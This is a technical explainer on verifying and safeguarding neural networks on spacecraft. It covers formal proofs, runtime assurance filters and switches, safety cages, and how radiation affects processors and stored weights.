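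Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. If the verifier treats each node's on and off states as separate cases, two nodes give four combinations, and 300 nodes give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, but the verifier has to determine which.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Take the region from 15 to 45 degrees as a single piece. The simple method gives *a* and *b* a maximum of 5 each, so the score could apparently reach 5. But *a* reaches 5 only at 45 degrees and *b* only at 15 degrees. A verifier can keep track of this by drawing a straight line above each node's output:

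a ≤ (angle − 15) / 6

b ≤ (45 − angle) / 6

When the verifier adds the two lines, the angle cancels out and leaves a + b ≤ 5. The score is therefore never above zero, which proves the property for the region without splitting it. Many modern tools combine such bounds with splitting.

### From ACAS Xu to current tools

The best-known early case of formal verification for neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises when and how to turn. Its original design used a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table, which cut the memory needed to less than three megabytes. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 hidden nodes.

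In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a tool that could verify these networks. It extended a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities to nodes that switch off when their input is below zero, and it split a node into its on and off cases only when necessary. Reluplex proved that one of the networks advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, over the whole stated range of distances, angles and speeds. It also found inputs for which other properties being checked did not hold. Some queries took more than a day, and at least one did not finish.

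These proofs each covered a single decision. They did not show that two aircraft would stay apart through a whole encounter, in which each turn changes the next input and the system may switch between networks.

Tools have since become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. The leading tools solve nearly all of the ACAS Xu queries, typically with a limit of about two minutes each. The competition has also included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Proving that a slight change to one pixel doesn't alter a large network's classification can be easier than proving that a small network behaves correctly over every position and speed of a spacecraft.

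Small changes to pixels are also a poor description of what happens to a real camera. *veriFIRE* (2026) reports an attempt to verify more realistic properties of an industrial wildfire detector. One was monotonicity, which means that the detector should not become less likely to report a fire as the fire gets brighter. The verifier solved all 2,011 queries about this within five minutes. Another was that the detector should still find a fire when the image has a physically plausible blur. This was much harder to verify because blur involves more variables. The researchers represented blur with an additional network and still have to verify that network as well.

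#### Proofs about a whole flight

Because a controller's output affects its next input, a tool that verifies a whole manoeuvre has to calculate the range of possible states one step at a time, using each range as the input to the next step. Any excess width carries over into later steps. If the tool makes the range 5 percent too wide at every step, an uncertainty of half a degree grows to about 66 degrees after 100 steps, and the result is useless. Hobbs and colleagues therefore consider formal methods impractical for complex spacecraft control, since these methods work only for small numbers of variables and short periods of time.

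*Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024) describes a different calculation for networks that guide a spacecraft along an efficient path. Its formula shows how small differences in the starting state change the state at a chosen event, such as reaching a certain altitude. The paper covers a transfer between planets, an asteroid landing and drone racing. The method was developed because random simulations alone may not be enough for future certification.

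*High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) applies such a formula to a simulated landing on the comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko. The starting position was uncertain by 25 metres in either direction and the mass by 0.1 kilograms. The calculation gave a 99.76 percent probability that the spacecraft's relative speed would be below 0.23 metres per second when it reached 250 metres above the surface. Engineers can calculate this without simulating thousands of separate landings, but the result is still a probability over a small set of starting conditions and applies to a mathematical model of the comet.

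#### What a proof leaves open

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that any proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world, and warned that the proof itself may contain an error. For example, a verifier that treats a network's weights as exact numbers can prove a property that is slightly false on a flight computer that rounds them. For the Sun-avoiding satellite, a proof that the network rejects every command within 45 degrees of the Sun would be strong evidence, but only if the attitude sensor reports the angle correctly.

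Formal verification is therefore most useful for small networks that have a few physical inputs and must follow a rule engineers can write down. Nobody has such a rule for recognising objects in images, so formal verification is least useful for networks that do this. A team can prove that slight changes to a particular image do not alter the network's answer, but it still needs ordinary testing to find out whether the network is right on other images.

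### ESA's verification project

ESA has studied both testing and proof for learned components. An earlier project, which ended with the presentation *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023), focused on simulating the whole system around a learned component. It started from the view that machine learning is very effective for autonomy but needs further work before it is suitable for mission-critical systems.

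The newer project, which covers telemetry, camera navigation and Earth observation, began in April 2025. ESA is working on it with Airbus Defence and Space and the Polish space company KP Labs. ESA lists two presentations from 2026, both about finding anomalies in telemetry. The project's website still has placeholders for its code and publications, so engineers outside the project have no measured results to check for any of the three uses.

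The first presentation combined formal verification with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an alarm threshold from past data. Suppose a network scores each telemetry reading for how unusual it looks. Engineers collect the scores of 99 normal readings that the network did not see in training and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. A new normal reading then has at most a 5 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, whatever the network's internal structure.

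That guarantee holds only while new readings resemble the old ones, and it doesn't limit how many real faults the network misses. Formal verification can add other evidence, such as a proof that small errors in a reading will not change the diagnosis of a particular fault. Among ESA's three uses, such proofs are probably easiest for telemetry, because a network may need only a few dozen sensor values at a time. Navigation and Earth observation depend on images, so the trouble with blur in *veriFIRE* is likely to recur there.

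## Safeguards that watch a learned component in operation

If neither tests nor proofs can show that a network is safe enough, engineers can use runtime assurance, in which a simpler, separate mechanism checks the network's commands before they reach the vehicle. The mechanism passes safe commands through and blocks, changes or replaces the rest. Engineers then have to prove only that the mechanism keeps the vehicle safe, whatever the network commands.

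Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why verifying a runtime assurance mechanism is usually easier than verifying the controller it monitors. The mechanism only has to prevent a few stated dangers, so its proof gets no harder as the network grows and still holds after retraining. But they want runtime assurance to add to engineers' confidence in the network, not replace it.

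Spacecraft already have a crude safeguard of this kind, called safe mode. After a fault, it turns the solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground, as *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes. Useful work usually stops until people sort out the problem. Newer safeguards aim to correct a bad command and let the mission continue.

### Switching to a trusted backup

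The Simplex architecture combines an unproven controller with a trusted backup. A monitor checks for approaching danger, and a switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the vehicle.

The unproven controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On the F-16, the system always uses this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots knew from training. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow during the manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a margin, meets the terrain.

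Like the cargo spacecraft's backup program, a switching rule has to act while there is still room to stop. Suppose such a spacecraft is 10 metres from a station and can brake at 0.05 metres per second squared. The highest speed from which it can still stop is:

v = √(2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 metre per second

At 1.2 metres per second the spacecraft needs 14.4 metres to stop, so it will hit the station even though it has not touched anything yet. The rule therefore has to check where each command would leave the spacecraft. Suppose the spacecraft is 11 metres away, moving at 1 metre per second, and the network commands an acceleration of 0.03 metres per second squared. A second later it would be just under 10 metres away at 1.03 metres per second, which is too fast to stop in time, so the rule rejects the command and brakes the spacecraft.

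The safeguard also has to determine when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the network may repeat the command that triggered the takeover, and control will switch back and forth. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) reports this "chattering" in a simulation. A latched design avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a specified condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

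### Filtering the commands

A filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing it. Engineers start with the state *x*, which contains quantities such as position and speed, and define a function h(x) that is zero or above in every state from which the vehicle can remain safe. These states form the safe set. In the docking example, with distance *d* and closing speed *v*, the function is:

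h = 0.1d − v²

The 0.1 is twice the braking acceleration. At 10 metres and 1 metre per second, h is exactly zero.

The filter then has to stop h from falling below zero, which it does by enforcing the control barrier condition:

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h is zero. The condition therefore lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set, where α(h) is large, but doesn't let it fall at all at the edge, where α(h) is zero. If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

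Let *u* be the acceleration towards the station, and choose α(h) = 0.1h. The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed grows at rate *u*, so h changes at a rate of −0.1v − 2vu. While the spacecraft is moving towards the station, the condition becomes:

u ≤ 0.05h/v − 0.05

Among the accelerations that satisfy this and that the thrusters can produce, the filter picks the one nearest to the network's command:

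minimize (u − u_network)², subject to the barrier condition and −0.05 ≤ u ≤ 0.05

The table shows the result when the spacecraft is closing at 1 metre per second and the network commands an acceleration of 0.03.

| Distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 20 m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 10 m | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

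At 30 metres the filter passes the command through unchanged. At 20 metres it prevents any increase in speed, and at shorter distances it brakes progressively harder. With a larger multiplier in α, it would intervene later and more abruptly. As long as h starts at zero or above, the filter never requires more braking than the thrusters can provide.

In three dimensions, with several limits, choosing a command means solving a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) enforced six limits at once on a spacecraft that inspects another. The network and a filter of this kind together took less than 20 milliseconds to run on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors.

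The docking formula for h takes one line, but finding h is harder for a complicated vehicle, and engineers may find only a very cautious one, or none. They can instead have the computer predict, during flight, where the backup manoeuvre would lead from each new state, though this takes more computation. The 2021 docking comparison measured computing time relative to a switch with a formula. A filter with a formula took 3.25 times as long, a switch that used predictions 11.31 times, and a filter that used predictions 13.33 times.

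### Limiting the commands a controller receives

A command governor changes a controller's goal before the controller acts on it. On the Sun-avoiding satellite, the network chooses a direction and an ordinary attitude controller turns the satellite to face it. A governor between the two could replace a forbidden direction, such as one 40 degrees from the Sun, with a permitted one.

A governor is useful when another company supplied the attitude controller and nobody else can alter its output. But the governor cannot directly control torque or turning speed. If the satellite tends to overshoot by 5 degrees, the governor has to forbid all directions within 50 degrees of the Sun, including many that would have been safe. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) describe governors as prone to such unnecessary intervention. They also consider switching more conservative than filtering, which can satisfy several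 limits at once with smaller changes.

### The ECSS safety cage

ECSS defines a safety cage as a set of rules that prevents a system from reaching any catastrophic state. The rules take effect in a warning zone, while there is still time to recover, and either block a change or force one.

The handbook's main example is a Moon lander with a learned component that estimates the distance to the surface so that the boosters fire at the right time. Firing too early wastes fuel, which is tolerable if the lander has enough in reserve, but firing too late causes a crash. The cage therefore mainly guards against late firing, which could result from a broken sensor or from conditions that were rare in the training data.

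ECSS describes several protections for the lander. The lander could carry one or two spare lidars, which measure distance with laser light, or add a camera. A conventional algorithm could estimate the distance in parallel with the network, and the cage would compare the two estimates. Another check would compare the incoming data with the training data. If the estimates disagree and the incoming data differ from the training data, the cage can use the conventional estimate. With three independent measurements, it can take a vote. ECSS also suggests giving the conventional algorithm more weight as the lander nears the surface.

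This arrangement reduces the network's advantage. If the conventional estimate is accurate to within 10 metres and the cage accepts any network estimate within 10 metres of it, an accepted estimate could be wrong by as much as 20 metres. The network may make a typical landing more precise, but engineers still have to plan the braking and fuel for a 20-metre error.

ECSS sums up its advice on choosing protections as "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." A second learned component adds its own failure modes and may share the first one's mistakes. ECSS therefore prefers a conventional algorithm for the second distance estimate, although its lander example does not rule out training another network on the camera images.

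The advice is a sound default, but it has a reasonable exception. Hobbs and colleagues' 2021 tutorial points out that a neural network can safely propose backup paths if a conventional monitor checks each one before the vehicle relies on it. When the network fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. A bad proposal then reduces performance, but safety still depends on the conventional check.

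ECSS acknowledges that cages restrict what learned components can do, and expects better verification methods to eventually make cages unnecessary. That seems a long way off for networks that interpret images, because it is still hard to verify their behaviour under even a realistic blur.

### Measured performance

Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. It guards against flying a working aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths, but this figure describes capability rather than results in service.

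The designers of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system wanted to avoid needless interventions, so they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study to define "needless", pilots dived towards the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers decided to count a pull-up as justified if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

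That is a design criterion, and the 2021 tutorial gives no rate of needless pull-ups in service. Even a very reliable monitor can raise many false alarms because it checks so often. If it checks ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm once in a million checks, it will raise a false alarm about every 28 hours. A false alarm during docking might use up some fuel and force another attempt, while one during a Moon landing could end the mission.

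There is much less evidence from spacecraft. In 2021 Dunlap and colleagues simulated a docking from 9.85 kilometres away, using an aggressive controller that broke the speed limits when unrestrained. Each of four safeguards, two switches and two filters, kept it within the limits. But the safeguards used the same equations of motion as the simulated spacecraft, so the test could not show how well the safeguards work when those equations are wrong.

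*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes an experiment on ASTROS, a laboratory platform, in which a predictive safeguard with a backup controller limited where the platform could point. In orbit, the satellite with the Sun-avoiding network kept its sensor out of the forbidden zone, but Hobbs and colleagues have left the analysis of its safeguard for a later publication. Readers therefore can't yet tell how often the safeguard stepped in or how often it needed to.

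Engineers can reduce interventions by teaching the network where the limits are. ECSS recommends adding a penalty during training for outputs close to the edge of the cage. The safeguard can also run during training to keep the vehicle in safe states, but researchers have not settled on the best way to do this.

### Bad sensor data and imperfect models

A filter with a flawless proof will still allow a collision if it receives the wrong distance. Suppose the station may be 2 metres closer than the sensor indicates, and the spacecraft takes one second to respond. It then has 8 metres in which to react and stop:

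v × 1 + v² / (2 × 0.05) = 8

The speed limit drops from 1 to about 0.85 metres per second. If the thrusters might also be 20 percent weaker than expected, it drops to about 0.76.

Designers can build such margins into the filter with a robust control barrier function, which requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. The guarantee applies only if the actual disturbances stay within that range. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* warns that the uncertainty estimates produced by navigation software do not supply the bound needed to set it. A position estimate that is within 2 metres of the true value 95 percent of the time can still be 5 metres off at other times.

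Designers also check the incoming data for missing signals and implausible values. Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a bad attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot then flies without its protection. An uncrewed spacecraft has no pilot to take over, so it needs a second backup that works without the failed sensor.

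### No safe state within reach

A backup is useful only if the vehicle has somewhere safe to go. An aeroplane can circle, and a satellite near another can enter a parking orbit, an ellipse around its neighbour that it can follow without using fuel. But a lander a few seconds from touchdown may have too little fuel to climb away and too little time to do anything except land.

The usual safeguard checks at every step that the lander still has a way out and, while it does, has the lander slow down or take another measurement. This works until the lander has to commit to landing. After that, the safeguard can still correct individual commands but can no longer provide a way out, so confidence in the landing has to rest on evidence that the landing software itself works.

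The escape route should also remain safe if the spacecraft breaks down. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* includes a rule that a spacecraft that loses its thrusters must stay clear of its neighbour as it drifts for an extended period. A docking spacecraft cannot follow this rule on its final approach because it is on course to touch the station.

Safety limits can also conflict. The quickest manoeuvre to avoid a collision might point a sensor at the Sun, and ECSS warns that the route from an unsafe state to a safe one can pass through other unsafe states. Designers can rank the limits so that the most urgent is handled first, as a pilot would do, or build one safeguard that searches for a manoeuvre satisfying them all. The single safeguard gives better results, but Hobbs and colleagues note in the tutorial that it adds much to cost and development time.

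A safeguard that keeps making a spacecraft back away from the station may keep it safe but leave it without enough fuel to dock. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most existing safeguards protect the vehicle without checking whether it can still finish its task. For cars, it proposes checking each high-level command against the remaining checkpoints and budget. A similar check on fuel would suit spacecraft.

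### Shared hardware and faults in the safeguard

If the network and its safeguard run on the same computer, one power fault can stop both, and a network that overloads the processor can delay the safeguard's command to override it. For software in criticality category B, ECSS advises designers to limit shared power supplies, memory and data connections. On a small satellite, a second computer may need more mass and power than the project can spare.

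The safeguard may also contain mistakes, so it needs checking too. Advocates of Simplex argue that its simple switching logic and planned manoeuvre are small enough for conventional verification. Filters are more complicated, so their designers rely more on mathematical proof. ASTM, an American standards organisation, has published a standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft. The standard is based on switching, but its second version allows other designs, including filters.

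Simple logic and proofs don't protect against a hazard that nobody specified. Every safeguard also adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another target. The 2021 tutorial therefore advises against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Perception with nothing to check it against

Runtime assurance works best for networks that issue commands, because engineers can check a command against the laws of motion. Networks that interpret images are much harder to check. A docking filter that relies on such a network for distance measurements inherits the network's errors, which is why the cargo spacecraft had a separate rangefinder.

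ECSS describes another safeguard, which checks the network's estimates against the physics of the spacecraft's motion. In its rendezvous example, a Kalman filter, which combines predicted motion with measurements, calculates limits within which the next distance should fall. If the network's estimate is outside those limits, the spacecraft relies on other sensors or moves away. This catches sudden errors, such as a jump from 40 metres to 55 in one second when the spacecraft is closing at half a metre per second. But an error that grows by a centimetre a second could go unnoticed and reach 3 metres after five minutes, especially if the Kalman filter includes the network's estimates in its measurements.

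An independent rangefinder would detect the drift. Where a mission can't carry one, engineers can check whether the images resemble the training data, but this check won't detect a network's errors on familiar scenes. They can also use a statistical monitor to predict when a network will perform badly, as the BetterNet watchdog does on the Sun-avoiding satellite. Such monitors are also fitted to data, and ECSS advises against using machine learning to guard machine learning, which is a good reason not to make a monitor the only protection.

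For some networks, there is no physical limit to enforce. A wildfire detector, for example, does not issue a dangerous command when it misses a fire. People on the ground can review the alerts and discard the false ones, but they will not see the missed fires if the satellite sends down only the images that triggered an alert.

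## Radiation and the processors that can fly

Tests, proofs and safeguards depend on the computer in orbit running the program that engineers approved. Radiation can prevent this by changing a stored weight or halting the processor. It also limits the choice of processor, and the most radiation-resistant ones are far slower than the chips machine-learning developers usually work with.

### What radiation does to a chip

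Accumulated dose wears a chip out slowly. Radiation leaves electric charge in the insulating layers, and as the charge builds up, transistors leak current, switch at the wrong voltage and eventually stop working. Engineers measure dose in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram of material) or krad (thousands of rads).

A single particle can also cause a fault immediately. In a single-event upset, the charge along the particle's track flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) explains that the device may keep operating with the altered value until something corrects or overwrites it. If the bit belongs to the circuits that control the chip, the whole device may hang until it is reset. Engineers call this kind of hang a functional interrupt.

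Latch-up can destroy a chip. The layout of an ordinary chip creates unintended transistors that normally stay off. If a particle switches them on, they open a path from the power supply to ground and stay on afterwards, and the current may burn out the chip unless something cuts the power. *Single Event Effect Hardness for the Front-end ASICs Applied in BGO Calorimeter* (2015) estimated that 86 chips in one instrument on the DAMPE satellite might suffer 22 latch-ups in three years. Changing the chips was impractical because of cost and schedule, so the paper considered protection in the surrounding electronics.

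### Low Earth orbit and deep space

Earth's magnetic field deflects many particles but traps others in belts. In low orbit, most proton exposure comes from the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where the inner belt dips close to Earth. Radiation damage also depends strongly on altitude. According to figures in *Radiation Damage Study of SensL J-Series Silicon Photomultipliers Using 101.4 MeV Protons* (2020), annual displacement damage (atoms knocked out of place) is about seven times as high in a sun-synchronous orbit at 750 kilometres as in the space station's orbit at 405 kilometres.

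Google engineers estimated that the radiation dose in a sun-synchronous low orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, is about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*).

Radiation doses are not always higher in deep space. The Curiosity rover's detector measured roughly 0.05 rad a day from cosmic rays on the way to Mars, or about 18 rad a year. But a large solar storm can add far more than that within days, and Jupiter's radiation belts are so intense that NASA put the Juno probe's electronics in a titanium vault with walls about a centimetre thick.

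The kind of particle changes too. Cosmic rays include heavy ions, which deposit much more energy along their path than protons do. Engineers express this as linear energy transfer, in MeV·cm²/mg. According to the DAMPE paper, belt protons can knock fragments out of silicon, and these fragments have values of up to about 13. A chip that latches up only at 20 or above would therefore be safe from those protons but not from heavy ions. Low orbit also has some heavy ions, and in the DAMPE estimate they caused nearly all the latch-ups.

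Microchip, the American company that makes NASA's new space processor, sells one version for low orbit and another for higher orbits and deep space. Its product summary, *PIC64-HPSC Series*, lists ratings of 50 krad for dose and 42 for latch-up for the low-orbit version, and 100 krad and 78 for the other.

### Defences and what they cost

Shielding adds mass. A box 20 centimetres on a side with aluminium walls 10 millimetres thick weighs about 6 kilograms, a large part of a small satellite's total. Walls this thick reduce the dose from electrons and slower protons, but the most energetic particles still pass through.

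Engineers can also harden the chip itself with larger transistors, extra circuitry or a different manufacturing process. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes hardened parts as expensive, slower and several chip generations behind, and rules them out for affordable AI data centres in orbit. A newer technique may narrow the gap. It adds structures to the silicon of ordinary chips without a complete redesign, and Microchip acquired it in October 2026, according to Elektronikpraxis' *Microchip übernimmt Technologie zur Strahlungshärtung von Chips* (2026).

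Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the computer find and reverse a flipped bit. Microchip's processor uses 72 bits for every 64 bits of data, which adds 12.5 percent to the memory needed and lets it correct one flipped bit per word. An 80-bit option adds 25 percent and can also survive the failure of a whole memory chip.

The simpler code can fail when two bits flip in the same word, so the computer "scrubs" its memory, reading each word and writing back the corrected version before a second particle hits it. Scrubbing 8 gigabytes once an hour means reading about 2.2 megabytes a second, less than 0.01% of what one of the processor's memory interfaces can carry.

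These codes protect stored data, but an upset can also occur during a calculation. Triple voting runs three copies of a circuit or program and takes the majority answer, which uses about three times the power and silicon, or three times the running time on a single processor. Lockstep needs fewer resources because it runs the same instructions on only two cores and compares the results, so an eight-core processor has the throughput of four. The computer can detect an error from a mismatch but can't determine which core is right, so it has to repeat the work.

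Voting among three copies of a network assumes that the copies fail independently. This assumption is more reasonable for radiation than for programming mistakes, because one particle rarely hits two separate processors. But voting cannot correct a mistake that the network learned in training, because all three copies share it.

Power cycling clears functional interrupts and can stop a latch-up if a current limiter acts fast enough, but restarting takes time. A spacecraft approaching a station at 0.1 metres per second travels 6 metres during a one-minute restart, so a separate system has to be able to stop the spacecraft.

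### Comparing the processors

The RAD750 is a hardened version of a processor from the 1990s. The GR740, made by Frontgrade Gaisler in Sweden, is a current four-core European equivalent. Microchip is developing the PIC64-HPSC for NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) project. Intel's Myriad X is a small accelerator for computer vision. NVIDIA's Jetson modules combine ordinary cores with a graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations at once.

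| Processor | Clock rate | Memory | Power | Rated dose | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD750, on Perseverance | 200 MHz | 256 MB | About 5 W | At least 200 krad | About 266 MIPS |
| GR740 | 250 MHz | External, set by the board | About 2 W | 300 krad | About 1,700 DMIPS |
| PIC64-HPSC | Up to 1 GHz | Up to 32 GB on each of two interfaces | Adjustable, no figure in the summary | 50 or 100 krad | 26,000 DMIPS, or 2 TOPS |
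| Myriad X | 700 MHz | 2.5 MB on the chip, plus external | A few watts | None | About 1 TOPS for neural networks |
| Jetson TX2 NX | Up to 2 GHz | 4 GB | 7.5–15 W | None | About 1.3 TFLOPS |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Up to 2.2 GHz | Up to 64 GB | 15–60 W | None | Up to 275 TOPS |

The last column mixes units because manufacturers report speed in different ones. MIPS are millions of ordinary instructions per second, and DMIPS are a version of MIPS based on a benchmark. TOPS are trillions of simple operations per second, usually on 8-bit integers, and TFLOPS are trillions of operations per second on numbers with fractions. TOPS and TFLOPS better indicate how fast a chip can run neural networks, but they are peak figures that real programs rarely reach. The top Orin figure also assumes that the network has a regular pattern of zero weights that the chip can skip.

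The memory and clock rate figures for Perseverance come from Lupu and colleagues, and the RAD750's 266 MIPS comes from Glitchwire, a technology news site. The Orin's power figure comes from *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026), which also reports that an Orin went into orbit in November 2025.

Commercial chips perform much better than space-grade chips on neural networks, but a space-grade chip may soon rival them. James (2026) reports in *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* that Starfire, which Intel designed for the US government, delivers up to 75 TOPS.

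#### NASA's new processor

NASA chose Microchip in 2022 to develop the chip and asked for at least 100 times the computing capacity of existing space processors. At 26,000 DMIPS, the chip runs ordinary instructions about 98 times as fast as the RAD750. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began testing it in February 2026, exposing it to radiation, heat and shock and running landing scenarios from real missions. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that the chip works as designed and appears to have 500 times the performance of the radiation-hardened chips now in use.

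JPL does not name the benchmark behind the figure of 500. The chip's vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, could account for much of the difference between 100 and 500. These units suit neural networks but would probably speed up a program of if-then rules less.

The latest radiation results are from Microchip itself. EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* reports that on 27 October 2026 the company announced results up to 200 krad for the deep-space version, twice its rated dose, and a successful latch-up test at 78.2 MeV·cm²/mg. In the single-particle tests completed so far, the chip's system controller had no uncorrected errors and needed no external reset. This result is for the controller and gives little indication of how often the eight main cores make errors.

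NASA still has to qualify the chip for space and has given no completion date. Until NASA qualifies it, the chip will limit the readiness level of any system built around it.

### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. The value is:

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

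For 0.5, the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction is zero. The effect of an upset depends on which bit it hits.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The last of these changes the exponent from 126 to 254. In a simple network, one such weight can dominate all other inputs to its node and make the output meaningless.

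A bit flip can change an 8-bit integer weight by much less. Suppose the stored integers run from −128 to 127 and each step represents 1/128. The computer stores 0.5 as 64, and the worst flip turns it into −64, or −0.5. No single flip can take the weight outside the range from −1 to just below 1. Engineers often convert weights to 8 bits anyway to save memory, so this protection requires no extra step. The network still stores some numbers in more bits, such as running totals and the scale factor that converts integers back into real values. A flip in the scale factor can alter a whole group of weights.

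A huge value is at least easy to detect, because a check can reject any number outside the range seen in training. Smaller changes can be more dangerous. The faulty Sun-avoiding network that engineers repaired by multiplying *b* by zero shows why. In floating-point format, zero is 32 zero bits, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into exactly 2. The score becomes:

score = a + 2b − 5

At 10 degrees from the Sun, *a* is 0 and *b* is 10, so the score is 15 and the network accepts the command. It would accept every command within 17.5 degrees of the Sun. A weight of 2 does not look suspicious, and the formal proof for the repaired network no longer applies because the weights have changed.

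Corrupted weights in a frozen model are simple to detect and repair. Engineers calculate a checksum of the weights before launch, and the spacecraft recalculates it at intervals and reloads a clean copy if the two checksums differ. The comparison is also one way to meet NASA's requirement to detect unintended changes to memory.

Most random flips do little harm. In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan flipped bits in an image classifier whose 8-bit weights held 93 million bits in all. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 chosen bits cut it from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent. Radiation strikes bits at random, so the first result is the better guide to space. The second shows that a few bits in an 8-bit network still matter far more than the rest, and that an average over many images is a poor measure of the harm the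 worst single flip could do.

### A neural-network chip in a proton beam

Flipping stored bits in software does not test the processor's own circuits. To test these as well, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran a Google tensor processing unit, a data-centre chip for neural networks, and its host computer in a 67 MeV proton beam.

The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at an accumulated dose of 2 krad, almost three times what Google expects over five years in orbit. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose tested.

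Upsets were more of a problem. When the chip ran transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, it gave a wrong result without warning about once per 17 rad. Google converts this to one error in about 3 million inferences, assuming one inference a second and 150 rad a year. The host also crashed or rebooted about once per 450 rad because of its processor and once per 400 rad because of its memory, or about 0.7 times a year in total.

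The figure of one in 3 million is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on the assumed inference rate. The number of upsets depends on time in orbit, so the chip would make about nine silent errors a year whether it ran one inference a second or ten. During a one-hour docking, the chance of at least one would be about 0.1 percent. A filter or independent rangefinder would usually catch an isolated bad estimate. But if an upset changes a stored weight, every later inference uses the bad weight until the computer reloads it. At one inference a second and one reload an hour, that could affect 3,600 results.

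Google considers this rate likely to be acceptable for inference but wants more study before training models in orbit. Smaller chips should have fewer upsets because fewer particles hit them, though differences in design can matter more than size. Google will also be able to compare its estimate with data from orbit, as *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* lists a satellite with four chips of the type tested that went into orbit on 1 October 2026. If these four run continuously in similar radiation and behave like the chip in the beam, they should produce about 35 silent errors a year in total.

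### Whether to fly commercial chips

Commercial chips are fast, and developers can run the same software in orbit as on the ground, which reduces the chance of errors when converting the network. The chips also have a respectable flight record. The Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars with a smartphone processor, and several small satellites have carried Myriad and Jetson modules.

Beam tests suggest that accumulated dose is rarely the main obstacle in low orbit. Geerling's *How much radiation can a Pi handle in space?* reports that a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, failed permanently only at 57.8 krad. At 150 rad a year, that dose would take almost 400 years to accumulate. But in a separate test, the same model reset every 39.3 rad on average, which would mean about four resets a year. *Space AI* (2025) reports that the Jetson Nano kept working under a moderate dose but performed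 noticeably worse.

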